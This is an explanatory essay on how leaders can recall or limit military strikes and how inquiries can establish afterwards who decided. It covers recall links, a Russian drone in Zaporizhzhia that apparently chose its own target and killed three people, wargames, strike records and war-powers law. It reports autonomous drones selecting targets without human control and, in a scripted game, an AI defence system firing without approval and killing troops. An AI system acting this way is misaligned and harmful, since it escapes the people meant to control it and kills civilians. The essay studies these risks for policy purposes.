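After giving the order, a leader can still stop an attack if a message can reach the weapon or its crew before it strikes. On 14 November 1998, Bill Clinton called off air strikes on Iraq while American bombers were in the air, because Iraq had agreed to let UN weapons inspectors resume their work. Donald Trump's cancellation of strikes on Iran in 2019 was easier because, by his own account, no aircraft had taken off.

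A leader can also make an attack smaller. On 24 June 2025, hours after a ceasefire between Israel and Iran began, Israeli aircraft were flying to Iran in response to missile fire. Trump publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home and called Benjamin Netanyahu. Netanyahu's office said that Israel had destroyed a radar near Tehran and held back from further attacks after the call.

### The last point of recall

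Both of these reversals depended on pilots with radios and enough fuel to fly home. Other forces offer less time, or none.

| Force | Last point of recall | What recall depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | Release of the weapon, or seconds before impact for some laser-guided bombs | A radio link, or the crew's own judgement |
| Cruise missile | Launch for types without a data link, late in the flight for types with one | A satellite link and a safe place to send the missile |
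| Ballistic missile | Launch | The launch crew |
| Remotely piloted drone | Release of its weapon, or seconds before impact if the drone is the weapon | A link and an attentive operator |
| Autonomous drone | Launch if it has no link, shortly before the attack if it has one | A link, or limits built in before launch |

An aircraft's crew can stop an attack without waiting for a message, for example if they see a bus beside the target. Even after dropping a laser-guided bomb, they can move the laser spot to open ground during the half-minute or so that the bomb takes to fall. But a crew that has lost contact with its leaders can also do something those leaders would have forbidden. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 nearly fired a nuclear torpedo when he could not reach Moscow and American ships were dropping depth charges (Keating 2026, *How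 AI could make wars go nuclear*).

Newer versions of the American Tomahawk cruise missile have a satellite link that lets operators send them to a different target in flight. This helps only if someone knows of a reason to change the target. Such a link would probably not have saved the school at Minab, because the people in command apparently still believed it was a military site.

A weapon that takes a long time to reach its target can't always be recalled. Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, might travel at 100 kilometres an hour, according to RAND, an American research organisation. At that speed, a 5,000-kilometre journey would take 50 hours, but radio barely penetrates seawater, so a president who changed his mind on the first day might have no way to reach the drone. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, says conventional underwater drones have a similar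 limit because their poor communications prevent quick changes of task.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. None was transmitting a radio signal. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In the *New York Times* investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that operators had sent the drone to the station and that its software then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

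The hardware is the strongest evidence. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters two unexploded drones. Each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. The drones had cameras but no antennas. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that the missing antennas alone would not prove that software chose the targets, because a drone without an antenna could follow a programmed route.

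The code is better evidence on that question. Ukrainian specialists say the computer's memory was not encrypted and held images of the terrain for navigation, as well as code that showed which objects, including propane tanks, the drone had been trained to attack. But the public has only their description of the code, and they work for one side in the war.

This evidence is harder to connect to the three deaths. According to Kramer, investigators examined debris from the fatal strike, but Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of that drone does not appear in the newspaper's article. Rzeczpospolita says the two intact drones came from earlier attacks, while Meduza's account suggests they came from the same one. The choice of propane tanks is an inference from the drone's training, since the drone never reached them. Outlook India adds that Russia has not publicly confirmed that the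 drone chose its own target. The drone was therefore probably selecting a target when it crashed, but this has not been proven.

The drone missed whatever target it had selected. A human pilot might have flown into the same wall, and people had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city. But an operator with a working link might have seen the people sheltering and turned the drone away. Without that link, whoever approved the flight could control only its destination, programming and launch time.

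### Why armies give up the link

Russia and Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. A drone without a radio link gives the enemy no signal to jam and doesn't reveal where its operator is. Kramer reports that drone pilots have become prime targets.

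Some ways of countering jamming still let operators call off an attack. Russia has widely used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. It also uses mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals, and came to rely on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. A cable can snag or break, and it limits how far a drone can fly. But the petrol station was 14 kilometres from the front line, and some fibre-optic drones can fly that far, so distance alone did not force the Russian operators to give up control.

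Ukraine has relied more on software that takes over near the target. In tests in September, its defence ministry required drones to lock on to a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot's help. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 18 seconds, so with this kind of guidance an operator can keep control until the last 18 seconds of the flight. If the drone has no link from the start, the operator has no control at any point after launch.

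Russia and Ukraine have both reportedly used drones that attack without a connection to an operator. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* recounts a Ukrainian drone engineer's claim that ten such quadcopters hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Nobody has confirmed the engineer's account. Ukraine's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation, but former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces were testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza. Either the rules allow such tests or the forces are not following them.

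Cutting the link helps a local commander get more hits and lose fewer pilots, but it removes the means of recall from the leader who may have to halt the attack for a ceasefire. That leader may not know this, because the choice of drone looks like a technical matter. An order requiring a working recall link for any flight over a city would return that choice to the political level.

### Jammed and forged recalls

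Officers can object that a recall link is a weakness, since an enemy may block a genuine message or send a false one. Jamming is a less serious problem for recall than for piloting. A pilot needs live video, perhaps five million bits a second, while a recall message could be 100 bits sent over one second. At the same transmitting power, each bit of the recall message would carry 50,000 times as much energy, so the message would be much harder to jam. The drone would only have to listen, which would not reveal its position. A strong jammer beside the target could still block the message, so the recall should reach the drone before it gets close to the target.

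Encryption makes a recall order difficult to forge. If every recall must carry a valid 64-bit code, a random guess has about one chance in 18 quintillion of being right. An enemy would do better to steal the key from a drone that failed to explode. The specialists in Zaporizhzhia say they could read everything on the computer they recovered. If a whole fleet shared one key, a single recovered drone could let an enemy turn back all the others. Each drone therefore needs its own key, and each message needs a number or timestamp so that an enemy cannot record a recall and send it again.

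If a forged recall succeeds, the attack fails, much as it would if air defences had shot the drones down. That risk is acceptable for most conventional attacks, but one stolen code might disable an entire nuclear force at once. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed fitting nuclear missiles with coded devices that could destroy them after an accidental or unauthorised launch, as test missiles already had. The United States has not fitted such devices to its operational missiles.

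A government can also require the weapon to turn back unless it receives permission to continue. From the late 1950s, American nuclear bombers sent towards the Soviet Union after a warning of attack would turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to go on. Unlike jamming a recall order, jamming this permission stops the attack. The rule therefore suits an attack on a depot better than one on a launcher about to fire, because the enemy could save the launcher by jamming the signal.

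### A delay budget

Even a perfect link doesn't help if the leader's decision arrives too late. Suppose a mediator reports that the enemy has accepted a ceasefire. Staff need four minutes to confirm the news and reach the head of government, who takes three to decide. The order takes five minutes to pass through the command to the right unit, and the crew or the weapon needs one more to respond. These 13 minutes must fit into the time left before the last point of recall. The figures are invented and fairly optimistic. The flight times below are calculated from assumed distances and speeds, except for the ballistic missile's 30 minutes, which match the nuclear timeline described earlier.

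| Force | Journey | Minutes in flight | Latest useful news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 1,000 km at 900 km/h | 67 | 54 minutes after take-off |
| Cruise missile with a link | 1,000 km at 880 km/h | 68 | 55 minutes after launch |
| Remotely piloted drone | 100 km at 300 km/h | 20 | 7 minutes after launch |
| Small attack drone with a link | 14 km at 100 km/h | 8 | 5 minutes before launch |
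| Ballistic missile | Between continents | 30 | 13 minutes before launch |
| Autonomous drone without a link | Any | Any | 13 minutes before launch |

A flight like the one in Zaporizhzhia would be over before a head of government could stop it, even if the drone had a link. Only the operator or someone nearby could act in time. The order should therefore let the operator, or an officer in the same room, stop an attack without asking anyone, but require a more senior person's approval to resume it. If an observer's warning takes one minute to reach the operator, the unit can still stop an eight-minute flight when the observer sends the warning within the first seven minutes.

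The time it takes to confirm the news affects the budget most. If staff need an hour to establish that a ceasefire offer is genuine, the total rises to 69 minutes and even the aircraft reach their targets first. A leader in doubt could tell aircraft with enough fuel to circle short of the target while staff check. Missiles and drones without a link can't wait in this way. A government that uses them should stop launching them as soon as it agrees to a ceasefire, and set the starting time late enough for the last weapon in the air to land.

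### What can replace recall

Armies have for centuries fired artillery shells they can't recall, but a shell lands within a minute or two at a place the gunner chose. An autonomous drone may search for half an hour and hit something its operators never saw. Limits on area, time and targets, like those in the model order described earlier, can narrow that difference, but the drone must be able to apply them itself when nobody can correct it.

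A limit on where a drone may attack is only as reliable as the drone's navigation. If jamming blocks satellite signals, the drone must navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, and it may drift over fields that look alike. If it can drift by 2 per cent of the distance flown since the last landmark, it may be 100 metres off course after five kilometres. A ban on attacks within 50 metres of a school would then not protect the school. The forbidden zone must extend farther than the largest likely error plus the blast radius.

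A time limit is more robust, because a clock needs no signal. But a drone still in the air when time runs out is carrying its explosive, and it can either blow itself up, which is dangerous over a city, or disarm itself and crash. Treaties have dealt with this problem for mines. The Hague Convention of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A 1996 protocol limits failure rates for landmines delivered by aircraft or artillery. No more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and with a back-up that deactivates the rest, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. No treaty sets a maximum failure rate for drones, but a minister could ask for one before approving a weapon that nobody can recall.

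Software could also cancel an attack at the last moment, for example if the camera detects people beside the target. Some experts cited by Kramer argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI for this reason, since a shell cannot check what it is about to hit. The argument is sound, but the benefit depends on what the software has been trained to detect. The drones in Zaporizhzhia were reportedly trained to find propane tanks, but there are no reports that they were trained to avoid people.

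Launching an attack in waves limits how much of it is beyond recall at any moment. Suppose a force has 60 drones that each fly for 20 minutes and can't be recalled. If it launches them all at once, a leader who changes her mind a minute later can save none of the targets. If it launches six every ten minutes, no more than 12 are in the air at once, and an order to stop launching spares everything later waves would have hit. But the last wave takes off 90 minutes after the first, and air defences that face six drones at a time will shoot down more of them. Russia also launched its drones at Zaporizhzhia in waves, according to Meduza, but nothing suggests it did so to keep the option of stopping.

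### Escalation in wargames

An attack is hardest to call off when both sides have handed decisions to machines, because one side's stop order does not prevent the other side's next move. CNAS, a Washington research institute, warned in 2021 that if combat became too fast for people to follow, they might lose control over escalation and find wars much harder to end. Most of the evidence on this comes from games.

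The best-known example is a wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players represented China on one side and the United States and its allies, including Japan, on the other, in a future where all of them had many autonomous systems. According to a summary by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States then used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. Japan and the United States next held exercises with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic, and China only watched.

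China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent unmanned aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China replied with a full missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

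RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The moves described in the Japanese summary suggest that misunderstanding contributed at least as much. China may have thought that sinking empty ships and shooting down empty aircraft carried little risk, but the allies treated the losses as grounds for killing a crew. People seem to have made that decision, and they did not make it in seconds. A leader who required a person to approve every shot could have escalated in the same way.

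In the game, China left many decisions to AI but had people aboard its submarine, while the allies kept people in charge of decisions and put machines at risk. RAND considers the allies' arrangement less likely to escalate, because losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate than losing people. It also left the allies reacting to China's moves. Players on both sides changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to show resolve. If the enemy overlooks such a signal, the side that sent it has given up some of its own control without conveying its resolve.

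One game can show that a sequence of events is possible, including one planners had not thought of, but not how likely it is. Other players might have ended the crisis at the blockade. The players also had to imagine how the machines would behave, because neither country had such forces in 2020.

Newer games have included people closer to government. Keating took part in one at Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025, in which political staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese officers. They had to advise their president on an AI system that coordinated a fleet's defence and had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. All the groups kept it in a human-in-the-loop setting, however dangerous the crisis became. In Keating's game the system still malfunctioned and killed American troops, and the United States moved towards an alliance with Taiwan. The organisers had scripted the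 malfunction, so the game doesn't show how often such systems fail. It suggests that cautious officials would want a person to approve each shot and would still need a plan in case the system fired without approval.

Expert players in a 2024 game on such plans, run by CNAS and Hoover, concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for unmanned ships and aircraft even if China refused to do so, or agreed and then cheated, Breaking Defense (2024) reported. A government could, for example, decide on its own to require a minister's approval before its forces attack a crewed vessel in response to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In RAND's game, that rule would have required a political decision after machines had been destroyed but before anyone was killed.

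## Establishing afterwards who decided

Six months after a missile hit the school at Minab, the Pentagon had not published its findings, and outsiders still did not know who had approved the target. An inquiry into such a strike has to establish who approved what and when, which data and software version they used, what the machine recommended, which delegation of authority applied, and who could have refused. It can do so only if somebody arranged before the attack to keep those records.

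### One strike with two sets of records

On the fourth day of the hypothetical campaign against missile launchers, an aircraft bombs a warehouse listed as a missile depot. The strike kills 11 workers from an aid agency that had been renting the building since the spring.

In one version of this story, the air force kept all its records. They show that software proposed the warehouse as a target with a score of 0.81. Until the day before, the software had ignored targets scoring below 0.85, but a colonel who needed more targets had the cut-off lowered to 0.75. Staff expected three deaths because the database described the building as disused, so the strike did not need the defence minister's approval. At 13:52 an analyst added a note about lorries with an aid agency's markings. A captain opened the file at 14:03:10 and approved the strike 12 seconds later without reading the note.

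In the other version, the air force kept one line, which states that user 4471 approved target 619 at 14:03:22.

| Question | Complete records | Logged click |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the strike, and when? | The captain, after 12 seconds | Somebody using account 4471, after an unknown time |
| Which data did they use? | A 14-month-old image and an entry marked "disused" | Unknown, because staff corrected the entry after the strike |
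| Which software? | The exact version, with the lowered cut-off | Unknown, because engineers have updated it twice since |
| What did the machine recommend? | The warehouse, with a score of 0.81 | Unknown |
| Which delegation applied? | The minister's written authority for strikes with up to five expected deaths | Whichever one the command now cites |
| Who could have refused? | The captain, but not the pilot, who saw only coordinates | The captain, as far as anyone can tell |

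Investigators with the complete file can restore the old cut-off and see that the warehouse drops off the target list. They would conclude that the colonel's change put it there, that the captain missed a warning, and that the minister had never asked to hear about changes to the settings. If they had only a record of the click, they would probably blame the captain, whose user account is the only one in the log. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled.

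Recording that a human was "in the loop" would not help the captain. The American military lawyer DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. DiNapoli adds that the phrase sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement and draws attention away from people who acted earlier, such as the colonel in the warehouse case.

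Investigators need to know the exact software version and the conditions on the day of the attack because performance can vary widely. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and Maven's rate fell to 30 per cent in snowfall, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). An inquiry that tested a later version in good weather could wrongly find no fault with the version that failed. It should also check what the software was intended for. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) point out that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that its operators later used it for targeting, which an earlier legal review might not have covered.

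*Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, argues that such reconstruction is impossible. In a neural network, hundreds of millions of numbers together produce a score, so neither the officer who approves a target nor a court can inspect the reasons for the score. That is largely true of the network's internal workings, but an inquiry can learn a good deal without inspecting them. If the air force saved the inputs, investigators can run the same version of the network again, replace the old image with a new one and see whether the score falls below the cut-off. Air crash investigators do something similar when they test a crashed aircraft's autopilot.

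This method has limits because small changes to the input can substantially alter a statistical system's output, so several changes might each appear to explain the error. A language model may also answer the same question differently the second time. The military therefore has to save the answer the analyst received, along with the question and any documents the model used.

Storage limits shouldn't prevent a military from keeping these records. At two gigabytes per target, the files for 1,000 targets would fit on one ordinary two-terabyte hard disk. Protecting the records from the people they might embarrass is harder. The system can attach to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the one before it, so that a later change breaks the chain of codes. If an inspector outside the command receives a copy every day, a commander can't replace the whole chain without being noticed.

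Officers will also adapt to what the system records. If captains learn that 12 seconds looks careless, some will leave the file open for two minutes while they do something else. A record of which images and notes they opened is harder to fake, but it doesn't show whether they understood them.

### Whether a machine can leave nobody responsible

*Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, contains the best-known argument that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. If a human pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow considers who could be held responsible when there is no pilot.

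The programmers might be to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the machine would learn from experience and might make choices they couldn't predict, Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to hold them responsible for those choices. He says much the same about the officer who sent the aircraft, because the officer did not choose the target and could not control the choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

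One reply is that the officer chose to use a weapon whose behaviour nobody could predict. Someone who releases a dangerous dog in a playground can't escape blame by saying that the dog chose the child. Similarly, Assaad and Dorsey write that commanders remain legally responsible for verifying targets and weighing civilian harm, whatever the technology and however autonomous it is.

Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. An army could treat the machine like artillery, which sometimes misses, and hold the officer responsible for accepting that risk. But he thought this would become less fair as the machine made more of its own decisions. His argument therefore depends on a machine that chooses for its own reasons. The drones that hit Zaporizhzhia reportedly looked for shapes such as propane tanks, so the comparison with artillery fits them much better than Sparrow's aircraft.

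Criminal law leaves a gap in holding superiors responsible for these attacks. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. For civilian superiors, who would include most ministers, prosecutors must show that they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Both rules require a crime by a subordinate. If software misidentifies an aid warehouse as a military depot and everyone acts in good faith, there may be no crime for which a superior could be guilty. The United States, Israel and Russia are also not members of the court.

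The head of government in the invented campaign approved strikes on depots and never saw the warehouse. Sparrow's reasoning would excuse her from blame for this particular mistake, since she neither made it nor could have noticed it. But she approved the word "depots", the ten days and the threshold of five deaths, and she can be asked to defend each of them. If her staff had told her that one nomination in 20 was wrong and she had accepted the risk, she would be answerable for the resulting deaths, roughly as a transport minister is answerable for raising a speed limit. If the staff had concealed the error rate, they would bear most of the blame. If nobody had measured the rate, she should have asked about it before she signed.

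The records would show which of these descriptions is true, so she has an interest in not keeping them. Even a good record may not lead to punishment. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children. Just Security's *Questions to Investigate U.S. Drone Strike in Kabul* (2021) recounts that US Central Command first said it had no indication of civilian casualties, then revised its statement the same day. Central Command admitted the mistake in September. Air Force investigators had video of the strike and access to the people who ordered it. They found errors, including confirmation bias, but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

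People, not software, had chosen that target, so AI did not cause the lack of punishment. When AI is used, the blame can be divided among more people. A political leader can still be held accountable without a trial, by having to explain the decision to parliament, pay compensation, or leave office.

### Wars without risk to one's own side

A legislature can decide whether a war may continue, what the armed forces may buy, and what the executive must report, but it can't approve strikes one at a time. The main American law on whether a war may continue is the War Powers Resolution of 1973. It requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities", a term it does not define, and to end the operation after 60 days unless Congress authorises it. The president can take up to 30 more days to withdraw safely.

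Barack Obama notified Congress of the air campaign in Libya on 21 March 2011, but American forces were still taking part when the 60 days ended in May. In June Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that the operation did not amount to hostilities. He gave four reasons, which he said had to be taken together: the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, escalation was unlikely, and the United States was using limited military means. According to the *New York Times*, American aircraft had by then struck Libyan air defences about 60 times since NATO took command, and drones had fired missiles about 30 times. The newspaper also reported that senior lawyers at the Pentagon and Justice Department had disagreed with Obama's position.

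Donald Trump's administration went further in 2025. On 2 September, American forces began attacking boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. The *Washington Post* reported that, as the 60-day limit approached, a senior Justice Department lawyer, Elliot Gaiser, told members of Congress that it did not apply. An administration official explained that the boats' crews could not endanger Americans, because most of the strikes were carried out by drones launched from ships too far away. The strikes continued and had killed nearly 200 people by June 2026, according to Amnesty International USA (2026), which considers the killings apparent extrajudicial executions.

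The administration's reading has some support. The resolution refers to introducing "United States Armed Forces" into hostilities, and a drone is not a member of the armed forces. In 1975 government lawyers told Congress that hostilities meant units exchanging fire with an enemy. Congress passed the resolution during the Vietnam War, when legislators were thinking about American soldiers who might die.

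However, the House committee that drafted the resolution said it chose the word "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict". The Trump administration has told Congress that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and it uses this claim to justify killing the crews. It is therefore claiming that the strikes are part of an armed conflict but do not amount to hostilities, which would give Congress a say. The resolution was also meant to give Congress a share in decisions that could lead to a larger war, and a bombing campaign can lead to one even if no American is within range.

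If the time limit depends on danger to a country's own forces, a president could avoid it by replacing pilots with drones, however many people the strikes killed. Koh's test would still cover some uncrewed wars, because a thousand strikes a day on a country with missiles would not be limited in means and could well escalate. The reasoning reported in 2025 offers less protection, since it relies mainly on the forces' distance from the enemy. Neither argument requires AI, but AI would make it easier to run a large campaign with few people near the enemy.

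Other laws have a similar ambiguity. Germany's parliament must approve armed operations abroad, which the statute defines by whether soldiers are involved in an armed undertaking. A soldier who steers a drone from a base in Germany would probably count as involved. It is less clear whether the law applies if contractors launch the drone and its software controls it from then on.

Congress could settle the American dispute by defining hostilities to include lethal force used remotely. A 2021 Senate bill proposed this but did not become law. In October 2025 the Senate also rejected a resolution to stop the boat strikes, by 51 votes to 48. Even if such a resolution passes both chambers, the president can veto it, and Congress then needs a two-thirds majority in each to override. The War Powers Resolution's time limit was meant to avoid this difficulty by ending an operation automatically, but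 it applies only if the operation counts as hostilities.

### What Congress asked for in 2026

Legislators can also require the records that an inquiry would need. Several senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and the Senate included parts of them in its draft of the annual defence authorisation act. According to Just Security's analysis in July, that draft would require commanders and operators to be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. It would also create a repository of incidents in which autonomous weapons or military AI failed. The House draft would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to software that materially influences decisions to use force, and require that people can audit and trace what the software does. The two chambers still had to agree on a common text.

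Two of the senators' own bills came closer to the question of who decided. Adam Schiff's would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or "class of engagements", and Mark Kelly's would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. Just Security objects that the bills barely specify which information to keep and focus on technical failures rather than civilian harm. In the warehouse strike, the software worked as designed, since the building scored above the cut-off, so a repository of failures might not include the strike. The commander accountable for the class "depots" might also never have seen the target.

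On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on the subject in Washington. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from universities, research institutes and human rights groups, and none from the Pentagon. The commission can't send a bill to the House floor, so the hearing could only inform legislation.

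Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She wanted tests under realistic time pressure and decisions that investigators could trace, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, advised legislators to ask how a system fails and whether anyone can audit it afterwards, and to worry less about how autonomous it is. This advice also applies to decision-support software.

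Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, asked whether the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI had contributed to each incident. Checking accuracy and reporting AI's role both depend on someone investigating the incidents. In May the Pentagon's inspector general had found that staff who worked on civilian harm had left or moved to other jobs, that funding for a database of such harm had ended, and that the senior committee in charge no longer met. A military that seldom investigates could truthfully report that it had found few errors caused by AI.

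Secrecy and opaque software make each other worse. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the combination a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. Legislators can't see the classified records, and the officers who can may be unable to explain the software's output. Critics outside the government can't test the system, and an official with access can truthfully report that nothing in the file shows an error. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the commission that much of the public's information comes from journalists and whistleblowers. Some has come out by accident, as in June, when a Pentagon official disclosed in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI that its chatbot, Grok, had contributed to Maven's work on strikes against 2,000 targets in Iran.

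Asking the Pentagon directly has produced little information. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether AI had helped to select the school at Minab and, if so, whether a human had verified the target, as Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reported. No public answer had appeared by the hearing six months later. Hegseth told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that the department follows the law. This settles little because the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the steps before those decisions, as Lyngaas (2026) explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A week after the hearing, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials again about possible errors in AI-assisted operations, according to Briseño (2026), in *Senators Seek Probe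 Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

The question about human verification may also be too narrow. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. If so, a better question is who received the warnings and who had the authority to act on them. Legislators could investigate this without exposing sources by having staff with security clearances examine the complete files for a random sample of strikes. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes much further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as a basis for targeting decisions until governments adopt rules. Such a moratorium could also end the automated checks for outdated targets described earlier.

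### What the public accepts

Voters are the last group a leader must answer to. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 adults online, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three of the uses involved lethal force and three did not. Within each group, the machine's role increased from analysis to acting alone. The average ratings in three of the countries were as follows:

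| Use of AI | Germany | France | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.94 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.71 |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 |

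In all nine countries, respondents preferred the non-lethal uses and gave the fully autonomous lethal system the lowest rating. But that rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. The AI-supported targeting at issue in Iran and Gaza was closer to the fourth and fifth uses, which people in these three countries mostly found acceptable.

The answers also seem to contradict one another. Germans agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, averaging 6.17 out of 7, yet they rated a system that makes such decisions on its own at 4.15. The wording may explain some of the difference, because the survey described a defence system on a battlefield. An attack drone over a city might have scored lower. About a quarter of the Germans and a third of the French did not rate the autonomous system.

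The best predictor of support was whether people thought AI benefits society. Each additional point on the scale measuring this belief went with 0.45 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.17 for a more hawkish view of military force. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons made almost no difference to support for the six uses together, although it clearly reduced support for the autonomous lethal one. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they feared an enemy would have it first, but the survey can't test that explanation. It ended two days after the war with Iran began, so it shows little about how people reacted to Minab. It also did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have the most direct experience of such weapons.

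*Political accountability and autonomous weapons* (James Igoe Walsh, 2015) used a survey experiment to test whom people blame when an autonomous weapon malfunctions. Participants still held political and military leaders responsible, but they also blamed the weapon's designers and programmers. This is evidence against Sparrow's responsibility gap as a prediction of how people will react, though not against his argument about whom they ought to blame. The participants knew that the machine had failed and that leaders had deployed it, which voters may not learn for months.

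These attitudes probably constrain a leader only weakly. Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more willing to support autonomous weapons if other countries were developing them, and a government can almost always say that they are. Jungherr and colleagues did not examine whether politicians act on public opinion. A leader would face opposition in every country surveyed if they announced that machines would choose whom to kill, but could expect much less if they described the same system as defensive, with a human in the loop.
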